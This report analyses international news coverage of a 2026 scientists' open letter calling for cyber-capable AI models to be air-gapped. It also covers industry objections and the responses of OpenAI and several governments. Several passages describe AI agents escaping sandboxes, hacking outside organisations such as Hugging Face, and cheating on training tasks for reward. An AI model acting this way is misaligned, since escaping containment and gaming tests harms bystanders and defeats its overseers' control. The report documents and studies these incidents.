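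Neither Reuters nor The Canadian Press made clear that the body was supposed to help models get online. Reuters reported that it would set containment standards, and The Canadian Press that it would standardise best practices, but both descriptions could also fit a body for keeping models offline. Readers who don't know about this role could easily overlook the word "initially" and think the letter is more hostile to commercial AI than it is.

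The dpa-AFX headline takes this furthest. The signatories did not say that evidence of safety would end the isolation, though an editor could reasonably have inferred it from "initially", which implies that something will. They would also have trouble defending "proven" as a standard, since they admit that people have only a limited ability to predict what a model will do. If developers had to prove a model safe before connecting it to the internet, they might never connect it. The letter instead proposes connecting models through better containment, which is useful precisely because nobody can give that proof.

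The headline also applies the experts' demand to "AI models" in general. Someone who read no further could conclude that 400 scientists wanted every chatbot taken offline, although the article's opening sentence limits the demand to cyber-capable models. A more accurate headline would have been barely longer. In *Scientists want tighter controls after AI containment failures*, an article for the Canadian site Digital Journal, Kervin (2026) writes that the signatories want "hacking-capable models cut off from the internet by default". This wording limits the demand to models that can hack, and "by default" allows exceptions without inventing a test that the models would have to pass.

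## How newspapers and websites around the world retold it

Apart from the news agencies, most outlets that covered the letter rewrote an agency story, or another website's version of one, without doing any reporting of their own. Some did so quickly. Sputnik Türkiye, the Turkish service of a Russian state media group, published *Bilim insanlarından yapay zeka çağrısı* (2026) on 13 October, about an hour after The Canadian Press published its report. The Pakistani daily The News International followed half an hour later with *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for global AI oversight* (2026). HuffPost Greece published Τσαϊλάρη's article the same afternoon.

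All three relied on Reuters, which wrongly attributed two claims to the letter, one about independent oversight and the other about voluntary commitments. An outlet that repeats both almost certainly got them from Reuters, directly or indirectly.

### The outlets and their sources

Sputnik Türkiye seems to have had a second source. It explains air-gapping and mentions "high-assurance" standards, terms that appear in the letter but not in the Reuters story as bdnews24 ran it. The writer may have looked at the letter or worked from an earlier version of the Reuters story.

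Two other articles also show signs of drawing on Reuters. *«Хрещені батьки ШІ» і 406 науковців закликали негайно відключити штучний інтелект* appeared on ВолиньPost (Volyn Post), a Ukrainian regional site. *Συναγερμός από 400 κορυφαίους επιστήμονες* (Amprazis, 2026) appeared on the Greek technology site Techmaniacs and includes the call for independent oversight.

Landymore (2026), in *Godfathers of AI Say Models Are So Out of Control*, combines reports from two news agencies for the American site Futurism. He credits Reuters for the proposals and quotes the letter through BNN Bloomberg's copy of the Canadian Press story. A day later, the Russian site Lifehacker published Вильтовский's *«Крёстные отцы ИИ» и 400 учёных потребовали запереть мощные нейросети в «песочницах»*, which probably drew on Landymore's article. Вильтовский names no source, but he covers much of the same material in nearly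 the same order, including a former Anthropic employee's warning that neither Reuters nor the letter mentions.

Two outlets, the Italian technology site Punto Informatico and the Canadian site BetaKit, worked mainly from the letter. Punto Informatico's *Oltre 400 scienziati chiedono la supervisione dell'AI* cites the letter as its source, although its first paragraph follows Reuters closely. Nichols' article for BetaKit adds the telephone interview with David Lie.

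The sources of the other three articles are unclear. These articles are *Yapay Zekânın Öncülerinden Uyarı*, on the Turkish software-download site Tamindir; Kervin's article for Digital Journal; and the undated *Deux « parrains de l'IA » et plus de 400 scientifiques exigent*, on the French programmers' site Developpez.com.

| Outlet | Date in October | Headline, in English | Apparent source |
|---|---|---|---|
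| Sputnik Türkiye (Turkish) | 13 | Scientists' call on AI: set up an international oversight mechanism | Reuters, perhaps also the letter |
| The News International (Pakistan) | 13 | Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for global AI oversight body | Reuters |
| Τσαϊλάρη, HuffPost Greece | 13 | AI: 400 scientists in the field seek a supervisory body to control AI | Reuters |
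| Nichols, BetaKit (Canada) | 13 | Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator | The letter and an interview |
| Punto Informatico (Italian) | 14 | More than 400 scientists ask for supervision of AI | The letter, with some Reuters wording |
| Landymore, Futurism (United States) | 14 | Godfathers of AI Say Models … Need to Be Airgapped for the Safety of Us All | Reuters and The Canadian Press |
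| Amprazis, Techmaniacs (Greek) | 14 | Alarm from 400 leading scientists: they want an international "brake" and checks on powerful AI! | Reuters or a copy of it |
| Tamindir (Turkish) | 14 | Warning from AI's pioneers: 400 scientists want international oversight | Unclear |
| ВолиньPost (Ukrainian) | 15 | "Godfathers of AI" and 406 scientists call for AI to be disconnected from the internet immediately | Ukrainska Pravda's technology site |
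| Вильтовский, Lifehacker (Russian) | 15 | "Godfathers of AI" and 400 scientists demand that powerful neural networks be locked in "sandboxes" | Probably Futurism |
| Kervin, Digital Journal (Canada) | 16 | Scientists want tighter controls after AI containment failures | Unclear |
| Developpez.com (French) | Undated | Two "godfathers of AI" and over 400 scientists demand immediate disconnection of models and an international governance body | Unclear |

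The headlines of The News International and BetaKit start with the same nine words, but that does not prove copying. Nichols had spoken to one of the drafters and gave a fuller account of the duty to report incidents than Reuters did.

### How the story reached Volyn

ВолиньPost covers Lutsk and the surrounding region in north-western Ukraine. It credits its story to Ukrainska Pravda, a national news site, and links to that site's technology title, Mezha. Much of the text recognisably comes from Reuters, including the 34 countries, the six companies in the White House accord, and LeCun's absence, with the mention of his shared Turing Award. The story had probably passed through three newsrooms and at least one translation before it reached readers in Lutsk.

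The demand for air-gapping changed most in the retelling. *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* says organisations should "initially default to airgapping cyber-capable models". Reuters wrote that developers should "initially" keep advanced AI models off outside networks and accept independent oversight. Its first sentence had limited the story to systems capable of cyberattacks, but this later sentence did not repeat the limit, so anyone who reused only the later sentence left it out.

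ВолиньPost gives three versions of the scientists' demand, with the mildest last. In the headline, they call for artificial intelligence in general to be taken off the internet at once. In the opening sentence, they "demand" that powerful AI models be isolated "immediately". In the middle of the article, they propose isolating models "initially" and "then" placing them under independent oversight. This last version is close to Reuters' version, except that "then" turns two conditions that would apply together into two stages. The article never says that the letter concerns models that can carry out cyberattacks.

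Both the letter and Reuters use "immediately" for the adoption of stronger containment, and the signatories wanted organisations to start with air gaps, so the word fairly describes when they wanted action. The headline is wrong about what should be disconnected and for how long. A reader who took it literally would think that 406 scientists wanted to switch off every online chatbot.

The description of the incident register also changed. In the letter, incidents would go to the body first and "eventually" become public, and Reuters kept the word "eventually". ВолиньPost described it simply as a "public register". It also dropped Reuters' limit to "significant" incidents, which happened to bring it closer to the letter.

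ВолиньPost quotes the letter's warning about far more damaging incidents in future, which Reuters had left out, and gives a figure of 406 signatories where Reuters had "around 400". Somebody along the way had apparently seen the letter, or a story that quoted it at length. Yet ВолиньPost also repeats the two claims that Reuters had wrongly attributed to the letter. Whoever found the quotation used it to liven up the story and does not seem to have checked the rest against the letter.

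It is unclear who strengthened the language. The web address of the Mezha article contains the words "scientists call to isolate AI models from the internet", without "immediately" or "godfathers". This suggests that the regional site added both words to its own headline, although web addresses often shorten headlines. The address also omits the restriction to cyber-capable models, so that may have disappeared earlier.

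ВолиньPost also added useful details that Reuters had not mentioned. It explained that in the White House accord the companies had promised internal controls and outside auditors, and that President Trump had called the deal "morally binding".

### Stronger verbs and a wider ban

The signatories call their three points recommendations and use "must" only for the reporting of incidents. The Ukrainian, Russian and French articles use "demand" instead. ВолиньPost has the milder "called for" in its own headline, so translation did not require the stronger word. "Demand" fits the reporting rule well enough, but it is too strong for the request for air gaps.

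Other small changes had a similar effect. Amprazis describes the safety standards as mandatory and says Hinton and Bengio are leading the initiative, although his first paragraph correctly puts them among the 400. Вильтовский writes that LeCun "refused" to sign, but Reuters had said only that he did not sign, which leaves open whether anybody asked him.

More seriously, some outlets dropped the letter's qualifications. The signatories proposed air-gapping only for cyber-capable models, and as an initial default. The News International kept the first limit but dropped "initially", so in its version the isolation was permanent. ВолиньPost and Developpez.com dropped "cyber-capable" from their headlines, and Вильтовский replaced it with "autonomous". That replacement changes which models would be isolated, since many autonomous models are bad at hacking and a model can be good at hacking without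 being very autonomous.

The News International also changed the reason for the demand. It wrote that voluntary commitments are not enough and that models should "therefore" be isolated, and it falsely said that the letter referred to commitments made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The signatories' actual reason is that people cannot yet reliably predict whether a model's actions will cause a security failure. That reason would still hold if every company kept its promises, whereas the Pakistani newspaper's reason would no longer apply once the companies accepted binding rules.

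Landymore gave the ban an end point, writing that AI systems should "first" be air-gapped "until they're proven safe". dpa-AFX used almost the same words in its headline, and Вильтовский used them in Russian. Neither Reuters nor The Canadian Press used the phrase. Landymore's is the earliest of the three articles with a known time of publication, but dpa-AFX's was out by 15 October, so either could have borrowed from the other, or both from someone else. The phrase makes it clear that the isolation would be temporary, but it may lead critics to attack a position the signatories do not hold.

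Landymore's readers could correct his paraphrase because his next paragraph quotes the letter's sentence about air-gapping, including the word "cyber-capable". Вильтовский kept the paraphrase but left out the quotation, so his readers had nothing to check it against. ВолиньPost's only direct quotation, the warning about future damage, also lacks any qualification that would have corrected its headline. Rewriters often cut quotations first, and in this case the quotations contained most of the letter's careful wording.

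Amprazis strayed furthest from the text. His headline has the scientists asking for an international "brake", which the summary above the article describes as a brake on the uncontrolled development of powerful AI. An editor checked the summary, according to a note. The letter does not ask anyone to slow development. The idea may have come from an earlier call to ban the development of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, which Hinton and Bengio had signed. A reader who opposed a slowdown could have rejected the letter because of this headline, yet found little to object to in its recommendations.

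### Godfathers and unrelated dangers

Four of the twelve headlines call Hinton and Bengio "godfathers" of AI, a nickname they share with LeCun. Both men signed, but the letter lists its signatories alphabetically and gives those two no special place. The nickname also draws attention away from the many computer security researchers on the list, though it is a natural choice for an editor because few readers outside the field have heard of Dan Boneh or Lorrie Cranor.

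ВолиньPost put a photograph of all three "godfathers of AI" at the top of its story, including Yann LeCun, who did not sign the letter. The article doesn't mention that he didn't sign until near the end. Several headlines, in English and other languages, described Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as joining or standing beside 400 scientists, although the 400 included them.

Hinton is known for warning about much larger dangers, and some outlets included such dangers in their stories. Вильтовский's article says under its headline that some experts believe AI could destroy humanity by the end of the decade. That prediction comes from Jacob Coxon, the former Anthropic employee; the letter does not discuss extinction. Landymore mentioned such warnings only as one cause of the growing alarm. Вильтовский then contrasts Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI, who favour slowing the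 AI race, with Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, who believes companies can build AI responsibly within ordinary limits. Next, he contrasts Hinton's and Bengio's fears of mass unemployment and catastrophe with LeCun's view that ordinary mistakes by developers caused the incidents. He ends by asking readers whether they believe in an uprising of the machines.

Developpez.com introduces the letter with other fears, reporting that AI models have learned to improve themselves and that false information from an AI used by the US military almost started a war with China. Whether or not those stories are true, an air gap around a hacking test would not address either problem. ВолиньПost and Вильтовский mention that AI companies are preparing plans for a large-scale disaster, which is closer to the subject but has no connection with the letter.

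HuffPost Greece placed a summary above Τσαϊλάρη's article that, the site says, was produced automatically by AI and may contain inaccuracies. The summary added the claim that models had entered the systems of governments as well as companies. The best-known attempt on a government site, at Library and Archives Canada, had failed. The summary also described the models as "remaining" isolated, leaving out the word "initially".

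These additions made a modest proposal look like part of a general panic about AI. They may have attracted readers who would have skipped a story about sandboxes, but they also hid how much of the letter could be accepted by people who doubt that AI threatens human extinction.

### Outlets that kept the qualifications

Punto Informatico gave the fullest account. It translated all three recommendations, kept both the term "cyber-capable" and the point that the default is an initial one, and explained that the signatories want better alignment as well as stronger sandboxes. It noted that the letter names no companies and told readers which ones the signatories probably had in mind. It also counted 12 Italians on the list of signatories.

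Even so, its translation changes the letter's meaning in two places. The Italian text describes air-gapping as "physical isolation", which is the usual meaning in computer security but stricter than the letter's "disconnecting from the internet". The more serious slip is in the recommendation that incidents be "eventually made public". Punto Informatico translates "eventually" as *eventualmente*, which looks like the English word but means "possibly" or "if need be". An Italian company could therefore read the recommendation as requiring it to report incidents to the body but leaving publication optional.

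Punto Informatico, like Reuters and The Canadian Press, left out the part of the second recommendation about methods that would give models more access outside the sandbox.

Sputnik Türkiye kept the word "initially", limited the proposal to models that can carry out cyberattacks, and explained air-gapping in a sentence. Otherwise it followed Reuters closely, including the mistakes. It used the claim about voluntary commitments as a subheading and put it in quotation marks, which makes Reuters' paraphrase look like the scientists' own words.

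Nichols described incident reporting most accurately. He wrote that every containment failure would be reported to the body and eventually made public, for learning and accountability. But his article never mentions air-gapping, so a Canadian reader of BetaKit would have thought the letter was about transparency. Futurism's readers that week would have learned mainly about unplugging AI. Kervin's one-sentence summary kept both limits on air-gapping.

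### Editorials, later coverage and the limits of the sample

Three searches of stored news found no editorial about the letter and no major newspaper that did its own reporting on it. The newspapers that did cover it, such as the Winnipeg Free Press, Morocco's Le Matin and The News International, relied on news agencies. BetaKit's call to Lie is the only interview with a signatory in any of the articles. However, none of the searches was specifically for editorials, and many large newspapers keep their articles behind paywalls, so these results are only weak evidence that major newspapers ignored the letter.

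It would not be very surprising if newspapers had given the letter little coverage. The Wall Street Journal broke the story of Google's intrusions, and The New York Times wrote about the attack on Hugging Face. Those stories had victims and facts that a company had kept quiet. Reporters have less to uncover in an open letter, and this one followed a summer of similar appeals.

Coverage dropped off quickly. Of the eleven dated articles in the table, four appeared on 13 October, four on the 14th, two on the 15th and one, Kervin's, on the 16th. The undated French article could be later, and nobody searched specifically for follow-ups, so a few later stories may well exist.

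The letter also competed for coverage with Anthropic's warning that small AI models might soon copy themselves across connected devices. On the day the letter came out, The News International ran a story about the warning, and Nichols linked to a CNBC article on the same subject. A new technical finding can produce further stories as other researchers test it, but a letter usually needs a reply from a company or a government to stay in the news.

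The sample probably exaggerates how sensational the coverage was, because free websites that depend on clicks are easy to find in a search and have the strongest incentive to write about "godfathers of AI". Four headlines out of twelve is therefore not a reliable estimate for the press as a whole. The sample also includes almost no radio, television or social media.

The searches also covered languages unevenly. One search in Polish found only *Geoffrey Hinton, laureat Nagrody Nobla i „ojciec” sztucznej inteligencji*, an article on the games site GRYOnline.pl about a different warning from Hinton. The searches did not cover Arabic, Chinese, Japanese, German or Spanish, though Europa Press reported the letter in Spanish and a German financial site carried dpa-AFX's story in English. The lack of a Chinese search is the most important gap, because an international body would need to include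 China's developers.

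## Objections to air-gapping, and what AI companies did

No prominent critic appears to have answered the letter directly. The main objections to its demands come from people who had taken a position on the summer's incidents before 13 October, chiefly Yann LeCun and Mark Zuckerberg, and from people in or close to the AI industry who thought isolating the models would cost too much.

### LeCun: the sandboxes were badly built

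Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reported LeCun's views on 1 October, twelve days before the letter came out. LeCun said the incidents were "totally preventable", the sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed", and many AI labs lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, had likewise called the Hugging Face break-in the "responsibility of OpenAI management". LeCun used to be Meta's chief AI scientist but now has his own company, AMI Labs. He was not speaking for Meta, although Reuters still described him as Meta's when it reported on the letter.

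If LeCun is right, the letter's first recommendation makes even more sense, because companies whose sandboxes leak need better ones, and disconnecting the models is the most obvious improvement. The signatories accept his reading as one of two possible ones and word it almost as harshly as he does.

He would have to be objecting to the rest of the letter, perhaps its call for more alignment research, or to the kind of people he associates with such appeals. He told Forlini that many people in AI safety have "an agenda to push", by which he meant effective altruism, a philosophical movement whose members worry a great deal about AI destroying humanity. That description fits the signatories poorly, since so many of them are computer security professors.

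LeCun's account is weakest where he claims that the agents did "exactly what they've been asked to do". Nobody asked OpenAI's agents to break into Hugging Face. *AI agents are going rogue* (Nolan and Shao, 2026) puts it more carefully, saying that the models did more or less what their training had taught them. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for completing tasks. If the model cheats and nobody notices, it still gets the reward and learns that cheating works.

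Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors looked at how OpenAI had graded the July test. An agent that could not solve a task got the same failing grade whether it admitted that or OpenAI caught it cheating, so it had nothing to lose by cheating. Knox considers this one of several likely causes of the cheating. It cannot be the only one, because most of the agents already had the flag, according to OpenAI.

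Nolan and Shao also describe an experiment in which Anthropic repeatedly rewarded a model for exploiting known loopholes in its tasks. In later simulations, the model was more willing to break rules for a good grade, and in one hacking exercise it attacked systems outside its assignment to look for the answers. Because Anthropic rewarded the cheating deliberately, the experiment shows that training can produce this behaviour, but not that training produced it in July.

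LeCun could reasonably call bad grading an engineering failure too, but a better sandbox would not correct it. A model that has learned to cheat will still tend to cheat once its developer sells it and customers connect it to their own systems, which is a good reason to want both of the letter's remedies.

A critic can share LeCun's dislike of talk about rebellious machines and still take the incidents seriously. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026), published on 9 September, calls "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that makes good clickbait and obscures important issues. Its headline nevertheless reports that increasingly concerned researchers want AI development to slow down.

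### Zuckerberg: companies have reason enough to be careful

On 15 September, about six weeks after Meta admitted that one of its models had hacked another company, Mark Zuckerberg (2026) argued on X that every lab has both the responsibility and the incentive to train its models safely. He reasoned that people will not want agents that don't do what they ask, and that a lab whose models cause harm faces "significant liability". He wrote that Meta had delayed its Muse models for several months to work on safety and security without first calling on everyone else to do the same. He also recommended independent evaluators, which Meta already used in several areas.

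*Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) placed Zuckerberg close to Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, who has said AI companies should "run as fast as they can". Вильтовский's Russian article on the letter quotes Zuckerberg contrasting the view that AI is a technology people can design responsibly within the usual constraints with the view, which he calls anthropomorphic, that it will be able to do whatever it wants. He says he is much closer to the first.

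None of this rules out air-gapping. Disconnecting a machine is an ordinary constraint, and a company could adopt it voluntarily, just as Meta says it delayed Muse for its own reasons. Zuckerberg's argument counts more against compulsory reporting to an international body than against air-gapping, since he expects customers and courts to discipline careless labs.

An organisation can sue over an intrusion only if it knows the intrusion happened. Three days after Zuckerberg's post, Google confirmed its model's intrusions, and only because a newspaper had found out. The public record the letter proposes would therefore help the incentives Zuckerberg described to work.

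Another problem with relying on customers is that the organisations the models broke into were mostly bystanders, and a customer might not mind that a model had hacked somebody else during testing. Competition can also reward the wrong things. Maurice Chiodo of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk told Nolan and Shao that the labs are "chasing shiny numbers", meaning high scores on tests.

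A different objection follows from Zuckerberg's essay *The Future is for Everyone*, which he published a month before the post. He calls a balance of power "the foundation of safety" and warns against leaving superintelligence in the hands of a few institutions. He does not discuss air gaps, but if the strongest models stayed offline, hardly anyone outside the companies that built them could use them. The signatories do want an international body to work out how models can go online safely, but they set no date for this, and a long wait would concentrate access in the way Zuckerberg fears.

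### The needs of defenders

No security researcher seems to have publicly criticised the letter, and many signed it. The closest thing to a professional complaint came in September, before the letter, from an anonymous security engineer at OpenAI. Ammon News' *OpenAI says it will no longer train its AI models on the…* (2026) quotes the engineer as writing that nearly every post they made on X drew five to ten comments about insecure sandboxes or unplugging the model. The engineer took these comments as a sign of a widening gap between the frontier labs and many other people and organisations.

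Others in the industry had opposed restrictions on cyber-capable models for different reasons. In June, executives and technical leaders in the United States and allied countries signed the *Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections*, which asked the US government to lift export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. They acknowledged that Mythos-class models are "quite good at finding flaws". One principle in the companies' August appeal, as listed in Engadget's *OpenAI, Google and dozens of other companies publish open letter*, was "Empower more defenders with cyber-capable AI."

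Hugging Face's experience is good evidence for that principle. When it tried to analyse the attack with tools from OpenAI and Anthropic, their built-in safeguards blocked the work, according to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society. It then turned to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and contained the agents.

However, Hugging Face's obstacle was the safeguards, and an air gap is a different restriction. A model can study the traces of an attack without the internet, so a defender could run it on isolated machines if the developer were willing to install it there. For a closed model, the developer would have to trust the customer with a copy of something it guards closely, so few hospitals could expect this.

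### A model under test

How disruptive an air gap is depends on where the model is and what it is for. It is least disruptive for a hacking test on a company's own machines, because the testers can work on a closed network and no customer loses anything.

Training is harder to air-gap, because models learn many tasks that involve the web. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher quoted by Ammon News, said that to keep its AI data centres offline, a company would practically have to station its researchers inside them, in places such as Iowa. He doubted that the safety benefits justified such a large burden on a company acting alone.

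Adler described an extreme arrangement in which the researchers lose their connection along with the model. A company can cut off the model and still let its staff work remotely. That is less secure, since any link creates a chance for mistakes, but it disrupts their work far less. His other point, about acting alone, is an argument for a common standard, because a company falls less far behind if its rivals have to accept the same delays.

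Some people think the labs should accept such drawbacks anyway. Ten days before the letter, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, had resigned and written in The Atlantic that AI labs should run like nuclear plants.

Keeping a dangerous model connected is also expensive. In August, OpenAI's new system for monitoring its models used about 20% as much computing hardware as the work it monitored, SiliconANGLE reported. OpenAI also tightened the security of its research environments that month, which caused "significant costs and delays", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. An air-gapped model would still need monitoring, but a fair comparison of costs has to include what companies already spend on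 the alternatives.

### A coding agent on sale

Suppose a company already sells an agent that writes and repairs software. The agent is probably cyber-capable, because finding flaws in code is part of its job. Customers reach it over the internet, and they want it to read current documentation, download other people's software and update programs that run online. A complete air gap would end the service for nearly all of them.

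Under a milder rule, the customer could send the agent work and receive the results, but the agent could contact nothing else. Such an agent would still be useful for reviewing code or writing a small program. But the rule would remove much of the reason to buy an agent instead of a chatbot, because the customer would have to fetch whatever the agent lacked and carry out every online step.

*An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* calls for safe ways to give models more access, which is the important part for coding agents. Developers could limit an agent to approved sites and actions at first, then allow more as they learn how it behaves.

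But the recommendation to air-gap also covers deployment, and a seller that took it literally would withdraw its product until somebody wrote the new standards. No company is likely to do that voluntarily while its competitors keep selling. The recommendation would have been more persuasive with air gaps for development and testing and graduated limits for deployment.

### An open-weight model

The developer of an open-weight model can keep it offline until release but cannot disconnect it afterward. The Center for AI Safety points out that developers can control how people use closed models and correct weaknesses in their safeguards, but have very little control over open models, which malicious users can alter to bypass the safeguards. A government could forbid people to connect an open model to the internet, but it would have trouble finding all the copies, many of them in other countries.

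One objection is that if only developers of closed models kept them offline, attackers would still have open-weight models while defenders lost access to the best closed ones. The companies that favour open weights are also influential. On 24 July, Huang shared a letter in which more than 50 companies argued that open-weight models widen access and support American innovation, although they did not ask for every model to be open. Nvidia, Microsoft, SpaceX, Palantir and 48 other firms then formed the Open Secure AI Alliance to promote such models for defence, Information Age reported.

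The best answer to this objection is that the letter is mainly about accidents. In the confirmed intrusions of 2026, a developer or its contractor lost control of a model during its own tests. An air gap could prevent that even if criminals could still misuse other models. It would do little to stop deliberate attacks with open-weight models, and the signatories should have admitted this.

Open-weight models are also the easiest for users to isolate voluntarily. A hospital can run one on a machine with no internet connection, whereas it has to send its data to the developer of a closed model. But nobody can impose an air gap on every copy of an open-weight model. For copies that users don't isolate, the only real control is the developer's decision whether to release the model, and the developer cannot undo a release.

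### Would an air gap have prevented the incidents?

Every confirmed intrusion needed an internet connection, so a working air gap would have stopped them all. But recommending one might not have been enough, because several of the companies or their testers thought they had already disconnected the model.

| Incident in 2026 | How the model got online | Would a working air gap have prevented it? | Would a recommendation to air-gap have been enough? |
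|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Got out of a sandbox with no direct connection | Yes | Doubtful, since OpenAI might have thought it already complied |
| Anthropic's three intrusions | Test machines online by mistake | Yes | No, since Anthropic believed they were offline |
| Google's three intrusions | Connected by mistake | Yes | Probably not |
| Meta's intrusion | Outside tester's misconfiguration | Yes | Probably not |
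| Edits to a German wiki | Unclear | Yes, if the agents were in training or tests | Unclear |
| Attempt on Library and Archives Canada | Unclear | Yes, if the agent was in training or a test | Unclear |
| OpenAI's six cases disclosed in September | Varied | Only those that needed a connection | Only in part |
| OpenAI's frontier model on 20 September | Exploited a misconfiguration | Yes | Doubtful |

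The Anthropic tests are the clearest example, because neither the company nor its contractor Irregular knew that the machines were online. If the scientists had published their letter in April, Anthropic could honestly have replied that it was already following the recommendation for these tests. To prevent the intrusions, somebody would have had to test the connection before starting the model and take responsibility for the result. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026) reports that Meta's case also involved an outside testing company's misconfiguration. A rule for developers therefore needs to specify whether the developer or the testing company checks the connection.

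LeCun's diagnosis is most convincing for these mistakes and less so for the Hugging Face case, where the agents got past a barrier that was at least partly working.

Ammon News reports that in September one of OpenAI's frontier models exploited a misconfiguration to reach the internet. This happened two months after OpenAI had traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, and a month after it had announced tighter security. If a company can leave such an opening even when a recent scare has put it on high alert, it needs both an air gap and a way to notice quickly when the air gap has failed.

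### What the companies changed

OpenAI had begun to isolate its models well before the letter. After the Hugging Face incident, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters for any work that let them execute code or use tools that could reach the internet, Help Net Security reported. It later restored a more limited way to run code and assessed each type of work before letting it resume.

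Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), published on 18 August, reported that the pause was the first time OpenAI had halted aspects of development over safety concerns. OpenAI's new model, Astra, had met the company's critical threshold for cybersecurity. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that the industry should start building tools to coordinate such pacing "across labs and across countries". The scientists never defined a cyber-capable model, but OpenAI's threshold shows that it evidently had its own definition for the most dangerous ones.

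OpenAI disclosed six incidents on 16 September, the first under a new disclosure framework, according to *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026). On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A safety case is an evidence-based argument about risk, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI described full safety cases as an aspiration, because each new level of AI capability brings complications that are hard to foresee.

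The breach of 20 September led OpenAI to pause training for the rest of the month while it developed and tested new ways to secure its models. It announced the pause the weekend before the letter came out. Anthropic began limiting its newest models' access to the live internet about two weeks before 23 October, and so a few days before the letter.

On 23 October, ten days after the scientists' request, OpenAI announced that it would train frontier models on cached copies and simulated versions of the internet. This was the closest match to what the scientists had asked for. *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) described the decision as a response to a series of incidents. Ammon News quoted OpenAI as saying that, given the state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security, "the responsible approach is to conduct frontier model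 training with no internet access".

OpenAI's reasoning is very similar to the letter's. Both OpenAI and the signatories want isolation because people cannot yet predict what the models will do, and both leave room to relax it when predictions improve. But OpenAI had been working on the change since its September pause, and no company appears to have cited the letter as a reason for anything it did. The scientists are unlikely to have caused the announcement, though they may have made it easier to defend inside the company.

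The decision weakens the claim that isolation is impractical. People who worked at the frontier labs had insisted that training without the internet was nearly infeasible, and then one of the largest labs adopted it. Doing so may reduce quality, since a copy of a website can be out of date and a simulated one may not behave like the original.

*OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI's own agents tested the company's new barriers and found holes. It is better for the developer to find holes in a test than for a victim to find them, but the result also shows why it is not enough for a company to announce that its models are offline.

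On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* made the offline rule part of a wider policy with separate measures for research, staff use and public release. If monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, the work stops automatically, and OpenAI can halt the output of research models within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). During the attack on Hugging Face in July, OpenAI's models were on the internet for several days before the company realised, according to the Center for AI Safety. The new system should make that delay much shorter if it detects the access.

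The three stages also address the question of the coding agent, whether or not OpenAI had the letter in mind. The company contains models in sandboxes during research. Once its staff start using a model, it relies on alignment tests and close monitoring, and for public release it relies on protections against misuse and misalignment. OpenAI has therefore accepted something like an air gap for building a model but not for selling it. The policy includes a section on incident response and disclosure, but OpenAI runs that process itself, so it does not replace an outside body to which companies must report.

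Anthropic, Google and Meta do not appear to have replied to the letter publicly. Google and Meta also do not seem to have announced a rule like OpenAI's for training. Either company may keep its models offline without saying so, but outsiders have no reliable way to find out.

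## What the United States, Britain and the European Union did

The United States, Britain and the European Union do not seem to have answered the scientists' letter publicly, but all three made statements or decisions about escaping AI models in the same weeks. Some of these match the scientists' requests closely enough to be mistaken for replies. Here, a direct answer means a government statement that responds to the letter itself. Statements and decisions from before 13 October show only positions the governments already held, and later ones have no stated link to the letter unless the government mentioned it.

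Reuters did not quote a reply from any government on the day the letter came out, and none has come to light since. This is only weak evidence that no government replied, especially for Britain and the EU, where a minister could have answered a parliamentary question or a local reporter without attracting much notice.

| Government | Date in 2026 | Statement or step | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 29 September | Safety accord with six AI companies | Position already held |
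| United States | 9 October | White House task force tells AI companies to report incidents | Position already held |
| European Union | 9 October | Technology chief says the AI Act can deal with rogue AI | Position already held |
| United States | 11 October | End of the block on early British access to models | Position already held |
| Britain | 11 October | Plans to press for tougher AI security and international regulation | Position already held |
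| European Union | 14 October | News of an investigation into OpenAI and Anthropic | No stated link; may have begun earlier |
| United States | 15 October | Task force adopts its charter and commissions a report on AI risks | Later step, no stated link |
| United States | 12 November | Task force discusses national standards for reporting | Later step, no stated link |
| European Union | 13 November | National leaders discuss AI with Geoffrey Hinton | Later step, no stated link |

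The government actions that most closely matched the scientists' demands came in the two weeks before the letter, so the letter cannot have caused them. Later American steps mostly continued work already under way.

### The White House accord

In September President Trump still wanted to leave AI companies largely alone. Johnson (2026) reported on 22 September, in *Citing China, President Trump doubles down on hands-off approach to AI regulation*, that Trump had dismissed doomsday warnings and made American dominance over China his priority. One week later Trump signed a safety agreement with six AI companies.

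*Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) gives the accord's title as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence" and explains that Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general. Trump signed the accord on 29 September with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and xAI's founder Elon Musk. The scientists' letter came two weeks later, not a month later as Reuters reported.

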